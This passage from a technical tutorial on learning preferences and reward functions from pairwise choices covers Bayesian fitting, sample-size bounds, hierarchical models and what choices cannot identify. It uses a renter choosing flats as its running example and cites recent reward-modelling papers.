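The ridge estimate uses a prior but is only one set of weights, while Bayesian fitting gives the posterior, the probability distribution over sets of weights given the answers. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by its likelihood, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

In the earlier example, 10 minutes are equally likely to be worth $50 or $150. Suppose the renter accepts 50 more minutes of travel to save $500. The probability of that choice is 92% if 10 minutes are worth $50 and 8% if they are worth $150, so the posterior probability of $50 is 0.92 × 0.5 / (0.92 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5), or 92%.

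When the weights can take any value, the rescaling involves an integral that usually has no simple formula, so programs draw samples from the posterior instead. In the simplest version, the program starts from one set of weights and proposes a small random step. It always takes a step that raises the posterior probability, and it takes a step that lowers it with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old one. After many thousands of steps, the share of time spent in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. Newer samplers use the gradient of the posterior to make longer moves.

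With a very wide prior, the posterior from the 200 choices is close to a bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood weights, with the standard errors as its spread. Samples from the posterior can be used to estimate the chance that a decision is wrong. Suppose software has to decide whether the renter would pay $120 more to live 20 minutes closer to work. The best estimate of the value difference is −0.2, so the software should choose no. But the difference is positive in about 24% of the samples, which is the chance that this choice is wrong, so it might be better to ask the renter. Each sample contains both weights, so this figure accounts for the correlation between their errors. Treating the errors as independent would put the chance at 38%.

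This spread is only as reliable as the model and the prior. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian fitting to personalise language models, with weights on 16 to 29 measured qualities of a text. Their prior requires the weights to be positive and add up to 1, and it treats the scale as a separate unknown. They summarise the remaining uncertainty as the average posterior standard deviation divided by the average prior standard deviation, so a value near 1 means the answers have barely reduced the uncertainty.

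They also simulated users whose weights came from the prior. The 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25, so they were well calibrated. But intervals from the prior alone were about as accurate and about as wide, so there is little sign that the users' answers narrowed them.

With up to 100 comparisons, the posterior mean varied less between samples of answers than the maximum-likelihood weights did, but the simulated users often preferred the texts produced by maximum likelihood. For summaries of radiology reports, the Bayesian version won 28% of the decided contests after 100 comparisons and 44% after 500. This may be because the prior pulls every user's weights towards equality, which makes the estimates more stable but hides how users differ.

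Bayesian fitting can also use evidence other than choices. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded how long 30 people took to choose between mobile phone contracts and used an eye tracker to measure how long they looked at each feature. Their model multiplies the Bradley-Terry likelihood by a likelihood for response times and another for attention. It assumes that people answer faster when the options differ more in value, so a quick answer suggests a large gap, whereas the choice alone shows only which option the person picked. Jiang and colleagues found that the extra data brought the fitted models closer to participants' actual preferences. Their model also assumes that choices, times and attention are independent once the person's values are known, which would be false if, for example, a tired person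 both slowed down and made more mistakes.

### Treating every choice as correct

Some methods do without probabilities and assume that people never choose the worse option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a linear program of this kind, which searches for weights that satisfy a list of inequalities:

w·x ≥ ε wherever the person chose A

w·x ≤ −ε wherever the person chose B

Here ε is a small positive margin, and a further constraint limits the total size of the weights. Any weights that meet every constraint are a solution, so there may be more than one. For the four separated answers, the program could return any weights that value 10 minutes at roughly $41 to $53. The program can fit only separated answers, the kind for which maximum likelihood has no finite solution.

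A single mistake can make the program fail. Suppose the renter chooses 100 times between two flats, one of which is $500 cheaper but 10 minutes further away. The value difference is 4.5, so the renter can be expected to take the cheaper flat 99 times and slip once. No weights can make the cheaper flat both more valuable than the other, to fit the 99 choices, and less valuable, to fit the slip, so the program returns nothing. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same choices estimates the value difference as 4.6, close to the true 4.5.

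A mistake that contradicts no other answer goes unnoticed, like the slip on the $41 question that would rule out the true value of $50. In the Bradley-Terry model, the same slip is only 1.1 times as probable if 10 minutes are worth $30 as if they are worth $50, so it hardly changes the estimate. Programmers can soften the constraints by penalizing violations instead of forbidding them, but then they have to choose the size of the penalty, much as they would choose λ.

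Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose treating language models' answers as error-free, arguing that the Bradley-Terry model was meant for human behaviour. But language models can be inconsistent too. When Shen, Wu and colleagues used a language model to simulate their users, they showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the choices that stayed the same.

### How many choices are enough

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices. To reduce the standard error of the rent weight from 0.46 to 0.1, the statistician would need about 4,200 choices if the questions used only the two original types of pair. If half the questions compared flats that differed only by $200 in rent, about 480 choices would be enough. These figures rely on approximations that hold for large samples, and much of the recent theory is about what can be guaranteed for smaller ones.

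Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound for linear rewards. When the questions cover every direction, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of answers and C is an unstated constant. The number of answers the bound requires for a given error grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and halving the error takes four times as many answers.

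The error on the left is the root-mean-square error in the predicted value differences over the pairs the person compared, not the error in the weights. In the worked example, it is typically about 0.21, while the rent weight is off by 0.46. An estimate can therefore have a small error by this measure and still be wrong about new flats that differ only in rent.

The bound also depends on how large rewards can get, through γ = 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), where L is the maximum length of an option's feature vector and B is the maximum length of the weight vector. γ shrinks exponentially as LB grows, so raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of answers the bound requires by about 875. This is a worst case, in which the answers to very lopsided questions carry almost no information.

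Accurate prediction on the pairs people compared doesn't guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which software that picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, for any number of answers above one. An option that people rarely compared can get the highest estimate by luck, and the software then picks it. They propose instead judging each option by the lowest reward still plausible given the data. In the same problem, the loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

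Li and Xu remove the need to limit the weights in advance and allow any fixed set of questions that can identify them. They prove that a finite, unique maximum-likelihood estimate exists with high probability once the number of answers exceeds a constant times

B³ μ d^(3/2) log³ m

In this formula, B is the highest odds the renter's true weights give on any question, d is the number of weights and m is the number of options. The factor μ equals 1 when the questions cover the weights evenly and rises as coverage gets less even. Raising the odds on the most lopsided question from 3:1 to 9:1 multiplies the requirement by 27. Ignoring logarithms and powers of B, doubling the number of weights multiplies it by about 2.8, compared with 4 under an earlier result.

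With somewhat more answers, their theory also bounds the error in the weights themselves. Earlier bounds in effect multiplied the uncertainty in the worst-covered direction by the number of features, whereas theirs adds up the uncertainty in each direction. With 20 features and one badly covered direction, the older kind of bound on the squared error can be nearly 20 times as large. But neither paper's bound can be used to calculate how many questions to ask, because the constants are unknown.

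If the goal is only to put options in the right order, the weights don't need to be so accurate. Pukdee and colleagues start from the fact that an estimated value difference has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true difference, which they call the margin. Their bound on accuracy has this form, for whichever threshold k gives the best result:

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (D × complexity) / (k² × connectivity)

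The complexity term shrinks as answers accumulate, and D is a constant. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that will matter later. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which reflects how much the compared pairs vary in the direction they cover worst. If the features of future flats are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, connectivity is 0.09 for the two original types of pair. It rises to 1.2 after the statistician replaces the second type with pairs that differ only by $200 in rent.

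Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated data and on real preferences. In the simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. For the real data, they trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections of human or AI preferences, and tested all four models on one of the collections, UltraFeedback, after another reward model had relabelled it:

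| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-focused collections despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having lower margins and connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. Four collections are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity from those of other differences between the collections.

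### Borrowing strength across people

Few renters will answer even 480 questions. If many renters each answer a few, a statistician could fit one set of weights to all their answers, but that would ignore differences in taste. Fitting each renter separately would make most of the estimated weights very uncertain and some of them infinite.

As a compromise, a hierarchical model assumes that each person's weights come from a population distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates the curve's centre and spread together with everyone's weights. The population distribution then serves as the prior for each person's weights, but its shape comes from other people's choices instead of the statistician's guess.

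For a single weight, the result is approximately an average of the person's own estimate and the population mean, each weighted by one over its variance. Suppose commute weights average −0.8 across renters, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Our renter's 200 choices gave −0.5 with a standard error of 0.15, so the combined estimate is −0.56. If only 20 choices had given the same −0.5, the standard error would be about 0.47, and the combined estimate would be −0.71, closer to the population mean because the renter's own estimate would be less precise.

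This lowers the average error across people if the population model is about right, but it can give a poor estimate for someone unusual. A renter who enjoys reading on the train and answers only five questions will look like someone who dislikes commuting. If the population contains two distinct groups, the mean may fall between them and fit nobody in either. A mixture model gives each group its own weights, but Fang and colleagues call such models notoriously difficult to analyse.

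People can also share features instead of a distribution of weights. Shen, Wu and colleagues cite two methods from 2025, PReF and LoRe, that learn components of reward from many users and then estimate how much each user cares about each component. If a few components capture most of the variation in taste, a new user's answers have to determine only a few weights. Those weights can't capture a preference that no component represents, however many questions the user answers.

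## What choices cannot reveal, even with unlimited data

More answers shrink the standard errors, but some questions about the weights remain open however many answers there are. Suppose the statistician could repeat every question without limit and so knew the exact probability of each of the renter's choices. A quantity is identifiable if these probabilities determine its value. Weight vectors that predict exactly the same probabilities form an equivalence class, and the statistician can find the right class but can't tell which vector in it is the renter's. *UBP2* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from comparisons of behaviour, therefore treats the learned reward as a stand-in for the true reward, from the same class. Whether it is good enough depends on what the machine will use it for.

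### The missing zero point

Choices depend only on differences in value, so a renter's choices between flats can't show whether any of them is worth having. This doesn't matter if software only picks the best flat from a list, but it does if the software can also advise the renter to stay put. The remedy is to include staying put among the options the renter chooses from.

There can be more than one missing constant. If every question compares two flats in the same city, the statistician could add 10 to the value of every flat in one city without changing any predicted choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that values from reward models for language are likewise comparable only between items or features that similar comparisons connect. When people only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own missing constant, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe written for a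 different prompt doesn't show that the poem is better.

### The length of the weight vector

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice are the scale times the weighted feature difference, s(w·x). Doubling every weight and halving the scale leaves this product unchanged, so choices reveal only the product of s and w, not their separate values. Fitted coefficients of −1, −0.5 and 0.8 could come from a renter with those weights and a scale of 1, or equally well from one with weights of −2, −1 and 1.6 and a scale of 0.5. The second renter cares twice as much about every feature, but their choices are half as sensitive to those weights.

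For one renter, this affects neither the trade-offs nor the choice of the best flat. It matters when someone combines two people's preferences. Suppose two renters want to share a flat. The first has coefficients of −1 for rent and −0.5 for commute, so 10 minutes are worth $50. The second has −2 and −3, so 10 minutes are worth $150. Adding the coefficients gives −3 and −3.5, or $117 for 10 minutes. But the second renter's coefficients may be larger only because their scale is 2. In that case, their weights are −1 and −1.5, and adding these to the first renter's gives $100. It is impossible to tell from their choices which figure is right.

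A statistician can separate the two factors with a convention that fixes the length of the weight vector. Shen, Wu and colleagues, for example, use positive weights that add up to 1. The renter's coefficients for cheapness, closeness to work and size are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 2.3. Dividing by this sum gives weights of 0.43, 0.22 and 0.35, and the scale is 2.3. The convention makes the answer unique only by assuming that everyone cares the same amount in total, so any real difference in how much people care looks like a difference in consistency.

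As with the adaptive questions, error-free choices do not reveal the length of the weight vector, but they still reveal its direction if the questions are varied enough. If two weight vectors w and u have length 1 and point in different directions, a question with feature difference x = w − u distinguishes them. Here w·x is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between w and u, which is positive, and u·x is the negative of that, so a person with weights w chooses A and a person with weights u chooses B.

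Mistakes are therefore informative. With a scale of 1, our renter takes flat A 45% of the time, and someone with weights twice as large takes it 40% of the time. Without mistakes, both would always take B. But the statistician can infer the length of the weights from the difference between 45% and 40% only if the scale is already known.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how known margins can supply the missing scale. In its model, the score for a comparison is the reward difference minus a known margin, all divided by an unknown number q. For three options a, b and c, the reward differences from a to b and from b to c add up to the difference from a to c. Adding the scores for the first two comparisons and subtracting the score for the third therefore cancels the rewards and leaves only the margin terms, divided by q. With all three margins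 equal to 1, the result is −1/q, so a result of −0.5 means that q is 2. The method fails if the margins cancel too, as they would with margins of 1, 1 and 2. It also requires knowing the margins in the units of the reward before fitting.

Models that let the noise vary between options have a similar problem. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each response from a language model has an average reward and its own standard deviation. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no choice probability. They solve this by asking whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1, and a response clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time. On a normal curve, 84% puts the average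 one standard deviation above the low bar and 50% puts it at the high bar, so the average and the standard deviation are both 1.

Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are enough. Their method consistently beat the alternatives on four data sets in which people's preferences diverged. But the bars fix the scale only relative to themselves. The test labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the experiments don't show how consistently people would apply such bars.

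If the scale can change from pair to pair, much less is identifiable. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses an attention factor that can differ between pairs, and adds a default for each pair, which is a push towards one option regardless of its value. Any set of values can then explain any set of choice probabilities. For example, suppose the log-odds of choosing flat A over flat B are −0.2. A fully attentive renter who values A at 1 *more* than B would produce the same log-odds with a default of −1.2. Even without defaults, the attention factors can absorb the size of each value difference, so only its sign is identifiable. More choices of the same kind can't solve this, and neither can a Bayesian prior or a larger neural network by itself.

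Even the sign of the weights depends on an assumption. Our renter's choices could look the same if they loved high rents and long commutes but usually picked the flat they liked less. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model rules this out by assuming that the scale is positive. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers several experts whose reliability is unknown, and can be negative if an expert tends to choose the worse option. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all the choice probabilities the same, so which version the algorithm ends up with depends on the rewards it starts from.

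### Features that never vary separately

Learning three weights requires three independent feature differences. More generally, with d features, the table of feature differences must have rank d, which is called the rank condition. Otherwise, some nonzero change h to the weights w satisfies h·x = 0 for the feature difference x in every comparison. Then (w + h)·x = w·x, so the changed weights predict every choice just as well.

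The condition also applies to choices from longer lists. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) points out that a fixed set of m options provides at most m − 1 independent differences. A single list must therefore contain at least four flats to reveal three weights, however often the renter chooses from it.

Suppose every extra $100 of rent on the local market buys exactly 5 more square metres. In the units of the example, the rent difference is then always twice the size difference. Choices reveal the commute weight and the combination 2w₁ + w₃, where w₁ is the rent weight and w₃ the size weight. For our renter, this combination is −2 + 0.8 = −1.2. Weights of −0.48 for rent and −0.24 for size give the same total, so they predict every choice on this market, even though they imply that the renter dislikes space.

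A very weak ridge penalty would also give the statistician these weights, because they are the shortest vector that fits. Without a penalty, the software would probably report enormous standard errors, drop one of the features or fail to run, and the statistician would notice that something was wrong. A penalty or a prior removes these warnings without adding any evidence. Shen, Wu and colleagues prove that, given the part of the weights that the comparisons inform, the posterior for the rest is the same as the prior. The statistician should therefore check the rank of the feature differences before fitting.

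Real features rarely depend on each other this exactly, but strong correlations have a similar effect in any sample of realistic size. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) simulated travellers choosing routes through a network based on Shanghai's roads. They report that correlations among the travellers' values made the weights harder to learn.

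Exclusive flags break the rank condition. A flag is a feature that equals 1 if an option belongs to a category and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose every flat has gas, electric or district heating. The three flags add up to 1 for each flat, so the differences between two flats' flags always add up to 0, and adding the same number to all three weights has no effect on choices. Choices therefore reveal only how much the renter prefers one kind of heating to another. Statisticians usually set one of the weights to zero and measure the others relative to it. If the weight on electric heating is set to zero, a weight of 0.5 on gas means that the renter prefers gas to electric, though they may dislike both.

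Allowing richer answers helps only partly. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also lets people answer that two options are equally good or that they are incomparable, for instance when one is cheaper and the other more comfortable. The model has a weighted sum for each objective, and "incomparable" becomes more likely the more the objectives disagree. To identify as much as this model allows, the paper's design needs at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences for k features, which is six for our renter instead of three.

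Even unlimited answers identify only the total of the objectives and, up to a scale, the disagreement between them. With two objectives, the answers don't reveal which is which, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit equally well. This ambiguity doesn't affect software that maximises the total, but a designer can't work out from the answers how much the renter cares about comfort alone.

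### How many reward functions remain distinct

Researchers often test a learning method by drawing the true weights at random from a parameter space, the set of weight vectors considered possible. Some of these vectors may be impossible to tell apart. The counts below come from simple arithmetic, not published results, and assume unlimited choices between options that vary as freely as the flags allow.

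Two features whose weights can each be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 have 25 possible weight vectors. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a known scale, choices can distinguish all 25. If the choices are error-free, or noisy with an unknown scale, they cannot distinguish vectors that point in the same direction, such as (1, 0) and (2, 0). That leaves 17 classes, made up of 16 directions and the zero vector. If the two features are exclusive flags, only the difference between their weights matters, and it can take nine values, from −4 to 4. If choices reveal only the direction of the weight vector, they reveal only the sign of this difference, which leaves three classes.

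For d ordinary features, there are 5^d − 1 nonzero vectors. Two different vectors point in the same direction only if one is double the other. The doubles are the 3^d − 1 nonzero vectors whose entries are all −2, 0 or 2. Removing them leaves 5^d − 3^d directions, plus the zero vector.

| Features | Weight vectors | Classes from noisy choices, known scale | Classes from noisy choices, unknown scale |
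|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary features | 25 | 25 | 17 |
| Two exclusive flags | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| Six ordinary features | 15,625 | 15,625 | 14,897 |
| Two groups of three exclusive flags | 15,625 | 3,721 | 3,313 |
| Four exclusive flags and four ordinary features | 390,625 | 230,625 | 225,347 |

Losing the scale matters less as the number of features grows, because a smaller share of vectors have an exact double on the grid. Exclusive flags still make the true vector much harder to identify. If every vector on the grid is equally likely to be the true one, the best possible chance of naming it exactly is the number of classes divided by the number of vectors. This is 95% with six ordinary features and an unknown scale, but only 24% with two groups of three flags and a known scale.

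The last row is for the flight-booking game in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). Each customer has eight weights drawn from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which makes 5⁸ = 390,625 possible vectors. The paper's appendix lists four airlines, JetBlue, Southwest, American and Delta. The row's count assumes that four of the features are flags for these airlines and that each flight has exactly one of them. This is the natural reading, but the paper does not state it outright. If some flights were on a fifth airline with no flag, a known scale would make all 390,625 vectors distinguishable.

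If each flight has exactly one airline flag set, the four airline weights can all rise or fall by the same amount without changing any choice. Sets of airline weights that differ only by such a shift form a family, and each family has exactly one member whose lowest weight is −1. Of the 5⁴ = 625 sets of airline weights, 4⁴ = 256 contain no −1, which leaves 369 families. Combining these with the 625 settings of the other four weights gives 230,625 families for 390,625 possible vectors. Even a method that always finds the right family can therefore name the exact vector in at most 59% of games.

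Error-free choices reveal even less about flags than noisy ones do, and Lin and colleagues assume in their model that the customer always refers to the best flight. If a customer cares only about the airline, error-free choices reveal how they rank the four airlines but not how far apart they are. There are 75 possible rankings, counting ties, compared with the 369 families that noisy choices with a known scale could distinguish. No flight is half JetBlue and half Delta, so choices between airlines cannot test whether the customer places Southwest nearer to one or the other. If the customer also cares about price, price differences can reveal how far apart the airlines are, as long as prices vary enough to outweigh the difference between airlines.

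Software that only books flights doesn't need to distinguish between weights that always lead to the same choice of flight. A customer who gives all four airlines a weight of 1 and a customer who gives them all −1, with the same other weights, want the same flight from every list. If the software later added trains to the list, the first customer would be more inclined to fly than the second, and no number of choices between flights could have shown this difference.

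### Rewards for sequences of actions

Choosing a flat or a flight is a single decision, but many machines take a series of actions. Their reward function scores each step, which is a move from one state to the next through an action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually discounted. People can compare whole runs or shorter stretches of behaviour, and the learning algorithm has to divide the credit among the steps.

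Suppose software searches for a flat. Arranging a viewing costs 1, signing the lease afterwards is worth 10, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Arranging and then signing has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Now give each state a number called its potential, 5 for "viewing arranged" and 0 for the others. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the software enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

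new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ is the potential and γ is the discount, 0.9. The reward for arranging a viewing is now −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and the reward for signing is 10 − 5 = 5. The return is 3.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is still 8. Although arranging a viewing now has a positive reward, the software still has no incentive to arrange viewings for their own sake, because cancelling one now has a reward of −5, so arranging and then cancelling still has a return of −1.

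In any run, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so shaping only subtracts the starting state's potential from the return of an endless run. If all starting states have the same potential, every return changes by the same amount, and comparing complete runs cannot reveal the shaping.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined. "Noisy" in the table means that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known scale:

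| What people compare | What stays unknown about the reward function |
|---|---|
| Any stretches of behaviour, noisy | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete runs, noisy | Potential shaping with equal potentials at the start; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Any stretches of behaviour, error-free | At least the scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments also the spacing of rewards |
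| Complete runs, error-free | At least shaping with equal potentials at the start, the scale and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Lotteries over complete runs, error-free | Exactly those three things |

A lottery here is a gamble between runs, such as a 50% chance of one run and a 50% chance of another. The fourth row is only a lower bound, because Skalse and colleagues left the full answer open.

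The first row looks surprisingly good because not even a constant is left undetermined. The comparisons include a single step against an empty stretch, where nothing happens and the return is zero, so the log-odds give the step's reward directly. As in the renter's choices, noise helps because it shows how large a difference is, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetition.

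Comparisons in practice are often more limited. Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on length to future work, but one consequence is easy to derive. If all the stretches have the same length and none continues past the end of the task, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison. Suppose each week of searching has a reward of -1, signing a lease at once has a reward of 10, and the discount is 0.9. After adding 3 to every step, searching earns 2 a week, for a discounted total of 20 if it never ends, while signing at once earns 13. Software that maximised the second reward would search forever, although both rewards predict the same answers to these comparisons.

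### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. They sort all possible reward functions into groups that would produce the same data, which they call an invariance partition. They then sort the same functions by the result each would give in the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if every group in the first sorting fits inside a group in the second.

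Error-free choices between flats can reveal the direction of a renter's weight vector but not its length. Software can still pick the best flat without knowing the length, because all vectors with the same direction lead to the same pick. The length matters if the software has to predict how often a noisy renter will choose flat A, because vectors with the same direction but different lengths can give different predictions.

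Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are sufficient for computing the best behaviour in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour are an exception, because they may reveal only the order of preference. Suppose a flat near work is worth 10, a flat further out is worth 6 and having no flat is worth 0. The order would be the same if the further flat were worth 2. Now suppose the software can take the further flat or wait for a 50% chance of the nearer one, which is worth 5 on average. It should take the further flat if that is worth 6 and wait if it is worth 2.

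Comparisons between lotteries would reveal the spacing of values. Assuming linear utility can also help, because error-free choices between sufficiently varied flats then fix the direction of the weights, which determines the spacing up to scale.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each kind reveals something the other doesn't. But they also find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. They suggest that collecting data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity further.

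### When the environment changes

Ambiguity in the learned weights can be harmless in the market where they were learned but cause mistakes elsewhere. In the market where every $100 bought exactly 5 square metres, weights of −0.48 for rent and −0.24 for size predicted the renter's choices perfectly. Suppose the renter moves to a city where rent and size vary independently, and two flats there have the same rent and are equally far from work, but one has 40 square metres and the other 60. The renter values the larger flat 1.6 more than the smaller one, but the learned weights score it 0.48 lower, so the software picks the smaller flat. More data from the old city would not have prevented this mistake.

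Potential shaping is safer in this respect because its terms cancel however likely each step is. It therefore preserves the best behaviour even if those probabilities change, as long as the discount stays the same. With comparisons of complete runs, the danger is that steps that were unreachable during learning become reachable later, because the data don't limit their rewards.

Learning from observed behaviour instead of comparisons adds another danger, because reward functions that fit the same behaviour can recommend different actions when the odds change. Suppose a renter's application for a flat has a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 10 and rejection −2, so applying is worth 4 on average. A reward function that gives 0 for success and 8 for rejection has the same average, so software that observes only how often the renter applies can't tell the two functions apart. In a city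 where 90% of applications succeed, the true value of applying rises to 8.8, but the second function puts it at 0.8. If staying put is worth 5, the renter should apply, but software using the second function would advise against it.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the probabilities of what follows an action change, data of this kind do not constrain the action's average reward in the new environment. Asking the renter to compare a successful application with a rejected one would resolve this ambiguity, which is an advantage of comparing outcomes. The result also holds only if rewards depend on what happens after the action, not only on the action itself.

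Other people's behaviour can be part of the environment too. Bergerault and colleagues study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, as when rangers choose patrols and poachers react. Watching poachers respond to one patrol strategy may not reveal how they would respond to another. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which no algorithm that observes responses to only one fixed strategy can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss falls below a certain level. This holds for any number of observations.

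Their solution is to vary the leader's strategy, choosing the strategies that provide the most Fisher information about the follower's weights. The leader's loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulated anti-poaching task, this approach roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, including methods that had the advantage of observing play at a known equilibrium. Questions about invented flats similarly provide information about the renter's weights.

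## When people do not choose by a weighted sum

So far the renter's choices have followed linear utility and the Bradley-Terry model. Real people's choices often violate these assumptions. The fitting program still returns weights, usually without a warning, but what those weights mean depends on how the person actually chose.

### What a wrong fit returns

Pukdee and colleagues work out what the program would return with unlimited data. For each pair, let p be the true probability of choosing A and q the model's probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the gap between them:

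p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when p and q agree and grows as they move apart. Maximum likelihood picks the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the person's choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often the statistician asked about it. The closest model for one set of questions may therefore not be the closest for another.

Suppose a renter's liking for space levels off. Going from 20 to 30 square metres is worth 1.6, and going from 30 to 40 is worth only 0.2. The statistician uses plain size as the feature and asks about pairs that differ by one of these steps and nothing else. The renter takes the larger flat 83% of the time for the first step and 55% for the second. The model has a single size weight, so it predicts one percentage for both, and the best it can do is match the overall average. If other questions have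 put the rent weight at −1, the results are:

| Share of questions about the step from 20 to 30 | Fitted size weight | Implied value of 10 square metres |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.41 | $141 |
| 50% | 0.80 | $80 |
| 10% | 0.31 | $31 |

More answers would make each of these numbers more precise but would not bring them closer together. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the fitted scores approached the same target whether or not the data followed the model. But with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the data did not follow the model, compared with 2.8 when they did.

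The statistician can check for this by comparing predicted and observed frequencies for each type of pair. With equal numbers of questions about each step, the model predicts 69% for both, and a hundred answers to each would be enough to show the error. The statistician can then give each step its own weight.

### Deciding on one feature

Some people simplify a choice by ignoring how large a difference is. For example, a renter might look only at rent and take the cheaper flat 90% of the time, whether it is $100 or $500 cheaper. The log-odds of taking the cheaper flat are then 2.2 in both cases. A statistician who asks only about $100 gaps would estimate a rent weight of −2.2 per $100, and one who asks only about $500 gaps would estimate −0.44 per $100. Asking about both gaps shows that the linear model does not fit, because it predicts log-odds five times as large for $500 as for $100.

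Other people compare options one feature at a time, in order of importance. They choose the cheaper flat and look at the commute only if the rents are equal. A weighted sum can match this rule over a limited range. If rents come in steps of $100 and commutes never differ by more than 60 minutes, weights of −3.5 per $100 and −0.5 per 10 minutes reproduce every choice, because a $100 difference counts for at least 3.5 and the commute for at most 3. These weights imply that 10 minutes are worth about $14. Software using them would reject a flat that is $100 cheaper and 90 minutes further away, which this renter would take.

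To detect such a rule, the statistician can keep lengthening the cheaper flat's commute to see whether the renter switches to the other flat. If the renter never does, there is no trade-off to estimate. The statistician can then fit both the ordered rule and a weighted sum, and check which better predicts held-out choices.

Designers sometimes write these rules down. *MAPL* (2026), a paper on walking robots, has a language model compare pairs of runs. The model is instructed to weight accuracy in forward speed three times as heavily as accuracy in turning speed, and to consider gait only when both speeds are already very close to their targets. No fixed weight on gait can express that rule, because the weight would have to be zero in some comparisons and positive in others.

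### Weights that depend on the other features

Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked 104 students how likely they would be to accept imaginary COVID-19 vaccines. The descriptions combined three prices, four levels of risk and five levels of effectiveness. If people added up features, better effectiveness would raise the rating by the same amount whatever the price and risk. By Birnbaum's fitted values, moving from the worst to the best effectiveness adds more than 4 points for a $20 vaccine that causes sore arms. The same improvement adds about 1.5 points for a $10,000 vaccine that gave 1% of people in trials a heart attack.

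Birnbaum explains the pattern with configural weighting, in which part of the weight moves from an option's best feature to its worst. Effectiveness carries a weight of 0.17 when it is the vaccine's best feature, 0.38 when in the middle and 0.59 when the worst, so one bad feature can greatly lower the rating of an otherwise good vaccine. People rated the vaccines rather than choosing between them, and uneven use of the rating scale can also make features appear to interact. Birnbaum argues against that explanation by citing earlier experiments that relied only on the order of people's ratings.

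A similar test works for choices. The statistician repeatedly offers the renter a commute 20 minutes shorter for the same extra rent, sometimes between two flats of 60 square metres and sometimes between two of 40. Size cancels out of each comparison, so under linear utility the renter should take the closer flat equally often in both cases. If the renter takes it 73% of the time among the large flats and 50% among the small ones, the log-odds differ by 1. Adding a feature equal to commute multiplied by size, with a weight of −0.25, would account for this difference. But 20 features have 190 such products, so adding all of them would require far more answers.

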